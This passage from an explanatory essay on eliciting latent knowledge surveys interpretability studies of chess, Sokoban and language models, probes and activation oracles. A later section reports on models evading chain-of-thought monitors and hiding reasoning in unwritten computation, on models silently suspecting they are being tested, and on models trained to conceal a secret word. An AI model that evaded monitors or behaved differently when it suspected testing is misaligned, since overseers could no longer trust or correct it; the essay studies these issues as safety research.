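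The theorem rules out only a guarantee. A strategy could still be very likely to work, or could use a signal the simulator can't match. The argument from logic rules out fixing the meaning of the reporter's words from people's answers alone, but not fixing it by studying the network. Interpretability experts could work out what particular parts of the predictor represent, and trainers could reward the reporter for agreeing with those findings. The experts could also follow each concept from when it first appears in training, when the network may be easier to interpret.

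Both ideas have limits. If the experts make predictable mistakes, the experts take the place of the evaluator in the companion theorem, and the best-scoring reporter copies them. A predictor that trains new models as it runs forms new concepts after its own training ends, when people may no longer be following its concepts.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, from August 2026, relies instead on generalisation. The model learns to answer under several levels of oversight, and in deployment the developers ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. Suppose training covers levels 1 to 4 and the ideal is level 5. The model might continue the trend towards fewer mistakes, or it might answer at level 5 just as it does at level 4. Both behaviours fit the training data, so by the theorem's standard the method can't guarantee honesty unless something else favours the first. It could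 still make honesty much more likely, but only experiments can show whether it does.

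## Chess and Sokoban networks that learned to look ahead

Nobody has yet built a predictor like the SmartVault's, but researchers have looked inside smaller networks that appear to search. The best studied of these play games. They choose moves instead of forecasting footage, but choosing well takes some calculation about the future. A reporter would have to find the result of that calculation among the network's activations, the numbers it computes for a given input. Researchers can check what they find in game-playing networks because a strong program can work out the right answer.

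### Reading the third move

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) left out the tree search to test whether the network looks ahead by itself. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It takes one position and gives a probability for every legal move. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Even without search, its rating on the website Lichess is above 2,600.

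The researchers wanted positions where rules of thumb would probably fail. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles with one winning move, they kept the 22,500 that this network solves and a smaller, weaker version doesn't. In a typical solution, the player gives up a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player then wins. Each side's turn counts as one move, so the third move is the player's second turn.

The researchers used activation patching to see which squares mattered. They ran the network on a puzzle but replaced the activations on one square, in one layer, with those from a slightly altered position that calls for a different move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by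 an average of 0.55.

A component called L12H12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking that one connection, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Blocking the component's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

The closest thing to a reporter in this work is a probe, a small model that learns to read one fact from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues' probe predicts the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe gets only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so it can't be computing the moves by itself. The network's dimensions imply that the probe has about 100,000 parameters, less than 0.1% of the network's total.

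A translator for this question would therefore be short and fast, and it would report more than the next action. But the researchers trained the probe on the correct solutions and chose puzzles that the network solves. The network's prediction matches the truth in all of these puzzles, so 92% accuracy doesn't show which of the two the probe would report if they differed. The results are also weaker when the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, which is the case in 17% of the selected puzzles and 53% of the original ones.

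*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined whether the same network looks further ahead. Probes could read the fifth move less well than the third and could only slightly read the seventh, though they still did better than on a random network. Probes could also read the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no clear effect on the network's choice of move. A probe can therefore find information that the network may not be using, which wouldn't satisfy ARC's conditions for knowledge. Cruz could not settle whether the network is planning or recognising sophisticated patterns.

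### Finding the mate and playing something else

In many puzzles, the chess network selects the winning move at an intermediate layer but plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) showed this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by feeding the activations after each layer directly to the part of the network that chooses the move. This gives the move the network would play if it stopped at that layer.

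The same filters that Jenner and colleagues used yielded 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate. The look-ahead still works in these positions, and a probe identifies the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solves. In one example, blocking the connection in L12H12 cut the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the look-ahead was still improving the output, but not enough to change the network's choice. Under ARC's causal condition, this is a reason to say that the network knew about the mate even though it played another move.

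The network seems to forget these solutions because a preference for safe play becomes dominant in its last layers. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved.

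The network is trained to match the results of a tree search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training target didn't favor this caution. The most likely explanation is that caution helps in ordinary games and carries over to positions where it doesn't.

This makes it harder to say what a direct translator should report. Leela's network has a second output, the value head, which estimates who will win. When it is run on the positions that follow each of the two moves, it rates the winning move higher in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. So the network's final choice differs from the move that its look-ahead and value head support. An owner who asked "which move wins?" would want the answer from the look-ahead, but a reporter that had learned to explain the network's choices might never give it.

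A penalty that pushed the reporter towards early layers would recover some solutions that later layers discard, but it would give worse answers in most other positions. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network had a rating of 2,268, compared with 1,670 for the version that stopped one layer earlier.

### Moves the network decides against

Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz looked at 609 puzzles with two lines that the network rated about equally. Patching the square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to start the other line. This suggests the later consequences of both lines affect the choice.

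In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined the alternatives in more detail in a newer Leela network, BT4. They trained replacements for its components that break the calculation into simpler features, such as one that is active on squares an enemy rook defends. For each of the network's two most probable moves, they then found the 100 features that most influenced the move's probability. On average, the two lists shared only 7.05% of their combined features, compared with 0.17% expected by chance. When the network gave one move a much higher probability, the overlap was 1.63%. The calculation behind a rejected move is therefore largely separate, and researchers can still find it after the network has chosen.

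Lin and colleagues could sometimes also find out why it lost. In one position, White has a checkmate in one move, but the network gives that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Copying the "enemy rook defends this" feature onto the mating square lowered the mate's probability to 9.3%. Removing the feature that registers White's own pawn on g2 raised the mate's probability to 90.6%, although the pawn has nothing to do with the mate. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network overrated its need to defend.

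A translator could use this kind of evidence to answer questions about rejected plans, but collecting it took far more computation than running a probe. The researchers trained the substitutes on data from 800 million board squares, then changed features one at a time to measure their effects in each position. Many features are easier to interpret as part of such a calculation than alone, and some have no clear interpretation. A speed penalty would probably rule out a reporter that repeated this work for every answer.

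### Routes on a Sokoban board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around walls and onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps. The network has no built-in model of the game and no search program. But it is recurrent. It passes its activations through the same three layers three times before each step, which gives it time to revise a plan.

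For each square, the researchers tried to predict which direction the agent would next step onto it from, if ever, and which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Their probe reads the 32 activations at that square and chooses among five answers, which takes only 160 parameters. It did far better than a probe that read the board itself. Adding the activations at neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

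The labels come from what the agent does during the rest of the level, so these probes predict well beyond its next action. Their predictions, drawn on the board, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent sometimes starts with an obvious route, finds that it's blocked, and switches to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate, as one would expect if it was still searching.

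To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent's route | Same, random patterns | Box's route | Same, random patterns |
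|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied a lot between patterns. The 200 levels of each type also came from rotating and reflecting only 25 designs. Still, the real patterns did better in every layer, and the plan the probes decoded usually changed along with the behaviour.

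*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that the plan in a network of the same design can be read without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them hold parts of routes. For instance, a high number in a "box right" channel means a box that reaches that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

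Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the channels with earlier probes as ways to change the agent's action. For box movement, changing the channels worked 86.3% of the time, and using the probes' patterns worked 82.5%. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers explain that the probes also relied on channels that only happened to correlate with the plan.

The same can happen to any reporter trained only to give correct answers, because relying on a correlated variable works as well as relying on the real one until the correlation breaks. The human simulator is an extreme case of this.

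### What happens to a rejected route

The Sokoban network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it. When two routes take a box out of the same square in different directions, the stronger route suppresses the weaker one.

In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible in the network at first, but one disappeared within about two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed. A reporter that read the network after it had settled would find no sign of the rejected route. To recover that route, the reporter would need access to the first few passes or would have to repeat the search. Routes that the network will use later do remain, because separate long-term channels store them until then.

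The chess network goes through its layers once, so a recording of that pass still contains the activations behind the rejected moves. A recurrent network, like the Sokoban one, overwrites its own state. How much a translator can report about rejected plans therefore depends on the network's design as well as on the search.

Some information about a plan may never be stored. The Sokoban agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, but the path channels don't record how long a route is. The network extends every route at about the same speed, so the shorter one tends to connect first and be chosen. A translator could read the chosen route quickly, but to tell whether it was the shortest, it would have to count the squares itself and look for alternatives.

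Taufeeque and colleagues say that their network is a learned optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, and that its path channels partly measure how good each move is. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four other separately trained networks. When they made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, the agent solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. They present this as further evidence that they understood the mechanism, but 21 of the channels remain hard to interpret.

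### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The researchers in these studies knew in advance what they wanted to find and could describe it in human terms. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned entirely by playing against itself, is a harder case. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) showed that many human chess concepts correspond to something in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the network that people didn't have.

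Researchers used an optimization method to find directions in AlphaZero's activations that might represent a concept. They kept those that seemed new compared with human play and that another learner could pick up from examples. They then taught the concepts to four grandmasters using example positions, and measured how well the players found AlphaZero's moves before and after. The grandmasters improved, so top players can learn something from a network's internals that nobody knew how to describe beforehand.

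Four players are too few to say how large or reliable the effect is. If the teaching did nothing and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. The players might also have improved partly by getting used to AlphaZero's style. The researchers kept only teachable concepts, so they left out the ones that would be hardest to translate, which matter most for ELK.

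The experiment is closer to imitative generalization than to a reporter. The grandmasters received information that helped them predict a machine's choices, but the network did not answer questions in words. A player could learn to find AlphaZero's move without being able to say what it achieves, and imitative generalization has the same weakness.

### An experiment that would separate the two reporters

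None of these studies compares a human simulator with a direct translator. The probes learned from moves that were correct or that the agent actually made, so imitating a person's mistakes would not have improved their accuracy. For the two to fit the training labels equally well, which is the case ARC worries about, the labels would have to come from someone who is right throughout training and wrong in the test. The following design is a suggestion, not a published experiment.

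The predictor is Leela's network with fixed parameters. The reporter receives the board and all the activations, and outputs whether a proposed sacrifice works. A club player labels the training positions, and the experimenters use a strong engine to remove every position the player mislabels. They train many reporters with different weights on the two penalties, then test them on sacrifices that the club player misjudges. The 22,500 puzzles that a weaker network fails and Leela solves would be a good source of candidates.

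| Position | Translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Good sacrifice, obvious to a club player (training) | "it works" | "it works" |
| Good sacrifice that looks like a blunder | "it works" | "it fails" |
| Bad sacrifice that Leela overrates and the player rejects | "it works" | "it fails" |

In the third row, the translator is wrong and the simulator is right. This row distinguishes a reporter that reads Leela's beliefs from one that has learned to analyse chess positions for itself.

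Experimenters could also check by patching, leaving the board unchanged but replacing the activations on the third move's square with those from a position where the sacrifice fails. A translator should then often change its answer, while a simulator that works from the board should not.

The experiment also needs a probe trained on correct labels for the difficult positions. If that probe fails too, the network may not hold the answer in a readable form, and a reporter's mistakes would be weak evidence of whether training tends to produce human simulators or direct translators. Repeating the procedure on a network with random weights would show how much a reporter can work out from the board alone.

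A club player sees the whole board and is limited only by how far ahead they can calculate, while the SmartVault's owner can't see behind a tampered camera. A Sokoban version could reproduce the owner's limit by hiding half of the board from the person who labels the levels. That person would label whether a box in the hidden half will end up on its target, and the training levels would be ones where they can work out the answer from the visible half.

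Which reporter is smaller would depend largely on the choice of evaluator. The probe for the third move needs about 100,000 parameters, and one for sacrifices might need a similar number. Imitating a club player probably takes many more. One version of Maia-3, which belongs to a family of networks designed to predict human moves, has 5 million (*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, 2026). With a club player as the evaluator, a simplicity penalty would then favour the translator, as it did for small patterns in the Game of Life. But imitating a beginner who judges a sacrifice by counting the pieces after the next capture would take only a few parameters, so the penalty would favour the simulator. The experimenters could raise the evaluator's skill in steps from beginner to club player and look for the point where the preferred reporter changes.

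The downstream penalty would behave differently in chess than in the vault, because a simulated club player needs only the board, which is the network's input, and not any predicted footage. The probe for the third move works best after layer 12 of 15, so the penalty would count most of the network's computation against the translator and none of it against the simulator. To test the penalty as Christiano and colleagues intended, the labels would have to depend on the network's final output, for example by asking the club player whether Leela's chosen move is good.

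## Language models that search in written reasoning

Reasoning language models do much of their searching in writing. Before answering, they write a chain of thought in which they can try an approach, find a mistake and switch to another approach. This text is a working version of the scratchspace that Christiano and colleagues imagined. Rejected ideas remain in the text, whereas the Sokoban network erases them.

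A reporter for such a model might only need to read the model's written reasoning. If the vault's planner had written down the plans it rejected, the owner could have learned from them that a power surge freezes the camera. But the network computes every word from its activations, and it can reach conclusions in those activations that it never writes down.

An experimenter could test where a belief is held by changing the text and the activations separately. Suppose a model writes that the camera is frozen and concludes that the diamond may be gone. The experimenter changes the written step to "the camera is working" and lets the model continue. If the conclusion changes in 95 cases out of 100 (an invented figure), the belief is probably held in the text. If it changes in only five, the network had probably computed the answer elsewhere. The test isn't conclusive, because a model might treat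 the altered sentence as new evidence even if it hadn't relied on the original one.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". To find out whether it had chosen the rhyme before it began that line, the researchers changed its activations.

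They used a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two networks that start as copies of the model. One turns a set of activations into a description in ordinary language, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit.

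The researchers then edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and the carrots with cheese. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. With a strong enough edit, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, so the description probably captured only part of the plan. Still, before the model wrote the line, it had a plan that affected the words. This was a single couplet with no chain of thought, so it doesn't show how often a model settles on an answer before writing out its reasoning.

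In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions referred to the language of the answer well before the model switched to it, and suggested that the model believed, without saying so, that the user was a non-native speaker of English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

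The descriptions also suggest that the model sometimes suspects it is being tested without writing this down. Noqta, in a secondary account of the work, puts the rate at about 16% on one set of test tasks and 26% on another, compared with under 1% in real conversations. Nobody can compare these figures with the model's actual beliefs, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the signal weakened when they rewrote the tests to look more realistic, and it did. They also found that the descriptions often contain invented details. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring words is more likely to be true.

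### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers already use monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. OpenAI had seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's system card for the model, which describes a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its reasoning. According to the system card, just telling the model about a monitor can make it write much less.

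The trade outlet Forkast reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which means repeating internal computation without writing out the intermediate results. If so, part of the search happens in activations that the network may overwrite, as in the Sokoban network, instead of in the written reasoning. A reporter that reads only text would miss that part.

Reading the activations doesn't necessarily work better. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tests probes, small models that read a network's internal state to find where its written reasoning goes wrong. It reports that in one comparison, two kinds of probe did worse than a simple length rule in all 20 runs. However, the labels wrongly marked some correct answers as incorrect, and also marked answers that the automatic grader couldn't parse as incorrect. If the grader failed more often on long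 answers, the length rule may have done well partly by predicting the grader's mistakes.

### Alice, Bob and the layer that a probe reads

An older experiment separates a model's knowledge from its output more clearly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, the models were trained to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high. The 12 sets of questions also covered topics such as geography and whether one sentence implies another.

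The reporters were linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. In the main test, the researchers trained them on Alice's easiest questions and held out the hard questions and everything involving Bob. The rules "report the right answer" and "report what the model is about to output" fit the training labels equally well, but Bob's hard questions distinguish between them.

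The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing. They then calculated how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's the probe recovered:

(probe's score − Bob's score) / (Alice's score − Bob's score)

The best method scored 0.79 on average on questions harder than any in its training data, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on Alice's. It recovered about three-quarters of the gap between those two, so its probes mostly followed the model's knowledge.

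Probes on middle layers tended to keep tracking the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes copied the output. This fits ARC's argument for the downstream penalty on reading late variables, because by the last layers the network has computed Bob's answer, and a probe can pick up Bob's mistake as easily as the truth. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose margin over guessing in training was at least 95% of the best layer's. If guessing scored 0.50 and the best layer scored 0.90, they would take the first layer to reach 0.88. They proposed this rule partly because middle layers had done better on these same models, so their results are weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

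They also tried probes trained for consistency instead of correct answers. One such method looks for a direction in the activations that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. The method uses no labels, so the extra data added no wrong ones, but it did add Bob's way of answering, which is also fairly consistent.

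Generalising from easy questions to hard ones does not always work this well. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) fine-tuned whole models on questions of one difficulty and tested them on others. The gains often shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and training on the hardest questions sometimes made a model worse at easy ones. Those models answered the questions themselves, so the results don't apply directly to probes.

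### Asking one model about another

A probe can answer only the question it was trained on. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in words. These models are much closer than probes to the reporter ARC describes.

Each oracle is a copy of the model it reads, with a small set of added weights. The researchers trained it on about a million examples of three kinds:

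- questions about a model's hidden instructions, such as what tone they required;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement in it was true;
- predictions of the words that came before or after the activations.

The oracles were tested on models with secrets, although their training had included no activations from any fine-tuned model. In one game, a model had learned to give hints about a word without ever writing it. The best earlier method for reading the activations found the word 4% of the time, while the oracle found it 21% of the time. On a task with hidden instructions, the best earlier method scored 52% and the oracle scored 59%. The oracles also made many wrong guesses, because nothing in their training taught them to express uncertainty.

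Another test used models trained on facts about 100 invented people. The oracle received activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, then had to name a detail such as that person's favourite food or sport. It was right about 14% of the time on the openly available models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The openly available models could themselves answer over 80% of such questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not hold the facts robustly. A model given only a name may not have retrieved the person's favourite food, in which case the oracle would have to retrieve it.

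None of this tests whether an oracle would imitate a mistaken person. The training answers came from the text or from existing labels, and the researchers didn't arrange for a labeller to be right in training and wrong afterwards. But the design does carry a risk that ARC warned about. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that in its setup the oracle and its target share all their weights apart from the small additions. An oracle therefore starts with whatever model of human beliefs its target has.

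More relevant training data seems the obvious way to improve an oracle, but it can do the opposite. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, used models that each hid one of five words. They trained one oracle on ordinary activations, others on a model hiding the same word as the test model, and others on a model hiding a different word. In the clearest setting, the oracles named the word this often:

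| Oracle's training | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle that should have been a specialist performed worst. A simple probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle contained the information but didn't report it. Perhaps the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training but seldom useful for the answers. The differences were smaller for models that refused to talk about their word at all.

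This oracle was neither a direct translator nor a human simulator. It had a gap in what it would report, and questions about other words wouldn't have exposed that gap. A reporter might develop a similar gap if it were trained on a predictor that always planned its forecasts around the same hidden fact.

Researchers have also begun to train oracles on written reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) replaced ordinary web text in the prediction task with chains of thought written by the model under study. The argument was that continuing a web page requires little knowledge of what the model is thinking. The average score over three training runs rose from 0.244 to 0.274, where zero means chance. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), 5% of an oracle's training consists of predicting the next step in the chain of thought. That target rewards the oracle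 for predicting what the model will write, so it gives the oracle no reason to report a belief that the model won't write down.

The wording of a question can affect an oracle's answer too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers ask with the two options in both orders and average the results, because an oracle may be biased towards the option that comes last.

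### A reporter with no one to imitate

The natural language autoencoder differs in that nobody grades its descriptions for truth. It closely resembles the proposal in ARC's prize contest to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI. ARC objected that the reporter and the second AI could agree on a code, and that objection applies here too.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstruction goal doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activations. As safeguards, they start by training the first network on another model's summaries of the text, and later penalise it for drifting too far. The reconstruction accounts for 30–40% of the variation in the activations after the first stage and 60–80% after the full training. The descriptions also become more informative about things such as a user's occupation.

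Starting from summaries matters for ELK because a summary of a text contains what a reader would conclude from it. The later training adds information from the activations, but the descriptions keep the style of the summaries. Some of the invented details in the descriptions may be what a reader would expect to find, although the experiments don't establish where they come from.

### Features that stand out more than truth

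In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the choice between reporters. They studied methods that use either labels for much easier questions or no labels. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B received a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and the methods had to identify the correct one without any written reasoning. The researchers then added a cue to one of the solutions at random.

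When the cue was a character in the prompt who agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when the cue was extra punctuation, and less than two when it was a change of tense. This is probably because a person's agreement is more prominent in the network than correctness is. A reporter that follows such a cue fails in the same way as a human simulator, by reporting someone's opinion instead of the truth.

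In another test, the methods classified political statements. Nearly all sorted them more by political leaning than by accuracy, even when the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate.

The researchers also trained methods on computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe. This left few or no malicious examples to learn from, just as a well-run vault would provide few examples of theft. Only the method trained on separate easy questions scored above 0.75 at recognising malicious commands. It scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but 0.67 on the one with 8 billion. The researchers could detect the failures because these questions had known answers, but people couldn't detect them in the cases where they most need such a method.

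*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task on which language models are much better than people. Five annotators agreed with one another perfectly but were right on only 60% of the test questions. A method that used no human labels reached 80%, as good as training on correct labels, while the model used less of what it knew when prompted with the annotators' answers. The label-free method failed when the researchers secretly defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, because the model did not already associate the sun with quality.

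### Telling the model who is grading

The method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* has no separate reporter. It asks the model for answers suited to a better grader than any in training. In the paper's arithmetic experiment, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model judges whether it is correct. A label in the prompt gives the grader's suggestibility, s, which is also the reward the model gets for accepting a wrong answer.

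| Suggestibility | Used in training? | Reward for rejecting a wrong answer | Reward for accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Yes | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | No, held out for the test | 1 | 0 |

Training used values from 0.5 to 1.5. If the values were evenly spread, then without the label, accepting a wrong answer would earn 1 on average, the same as rejecting it. The two choices would be tied, much like ARC's two reporters.

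The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers the model accepted, was 47.9% without labels and 21.6% with them. With randomly shuffled labels it was 47.6%, so the benefit came from what the labels meant. But in three of the nine training runs, the model kept the original model's tendency to agree. The models from the other six runs had learned both ways of answering, and the label determined which one they used, so they still agreed more when it described a more suggestible grader.

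The test is also easier than ARC's problem, because the model already earned reward for true answers in half of the training range and only had to continue that pattern. In the SmartVault, no level of oversight available in training would reward the right answer about the transistor attack.

A second experiment trained a model on politically slanted news articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked the model to write unbiased ones. The labels raised its even-handedness score from 49.8% to 64.8%. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels recovered a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted articles. The grader was another language model, closely related to the one that wrote the training articles, so its scores may favour their style.

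### Bigger reporters, but no erring labeller

None of these experiments tests how a speed or simplicity penalty affects whether training produces a translator or a simulator. That would require reporters of different sizes or running times, and a labeller whose mistakes they could copy. Every probe in the quirky-models study is linear, and every oracle in Karvonen and colleagues' study is a copy of its target, so reporter size never varies on its own.

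*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses language models of four sizes as reporters, which describe activations from Llama 3.1 8B. A trained adapter converts the activations into a form the reporter can read.

| Reporter's parameters | Loss (lower is better) | Similarity in meaning to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.917 | 0.323 |
| 4 billion | 1.639 | 0.369 |
| 8 billion | 1.563 | 0.368 |
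| 14 billion | 1.505 | 0.388 |

Larger reporters were generally better, but making the adapter four layers deep instead of one hardly helped. A simplicity penalty might therefore make a reporter less accurate even where there is no simulator to rule out. The study also found that a reporter could learn to answer classification questions fairly well without any activations, because the wording of the questions contained enough clues. It needed the activations mainly for specific facts and summaries. A penalty strong enough to favour small reporters could easily favour one that ignores the predictor's activations.

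The quirky models could supply the missing test, though this is a suggestion rather than a published experiment. Trainers would train reporters of different sizes only on questions Bob gets right, then test them on questions he gets wrong. Addition wouldn't work, because the only sums Bob judges correctly are false ones. The test could instead compare two other tasks. In one, Bob decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts another by looking for six negative words, such as "not" and "never". In the other, he decides whether a review is positive by looking for any of 2,000 positive words. Imitating him should take a much longer description in the second task, so a simplicity penalty should work more strongly against the simulator there.

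### From present models to every possible predictor

ARC is looking for a training strategy that works for every possible predictor. The probes' success on 96 models and the failures that Canavan and colleagues found with particular methods on two models are too limited to show whether such a strategy exists.

The experiments do provide some evidence about whether translation is already difficult. In the Game of Life example, translation became harder as the gap between the human's concepts and the predictor's grew, but current language models give some evidence of the opposite trend. Mallen and colleagues found that their probes recovered more of the performance gap in more capable models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) estimates that reducing one probe's error on a truth task to 0.13 would take 14,900 labels on a model with 7 billion parameters and 7,230 on one with 14 billion.

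These models are trained largely on human writing and answer questions that people already know how to ask, so more capable ones may represent human concepts more clearly. That trend could continue for a long time, but it could also reverse once a predictor gains accuracy by using concepts that people lack. A probe trained on human questions would not detect the reversal in advance.
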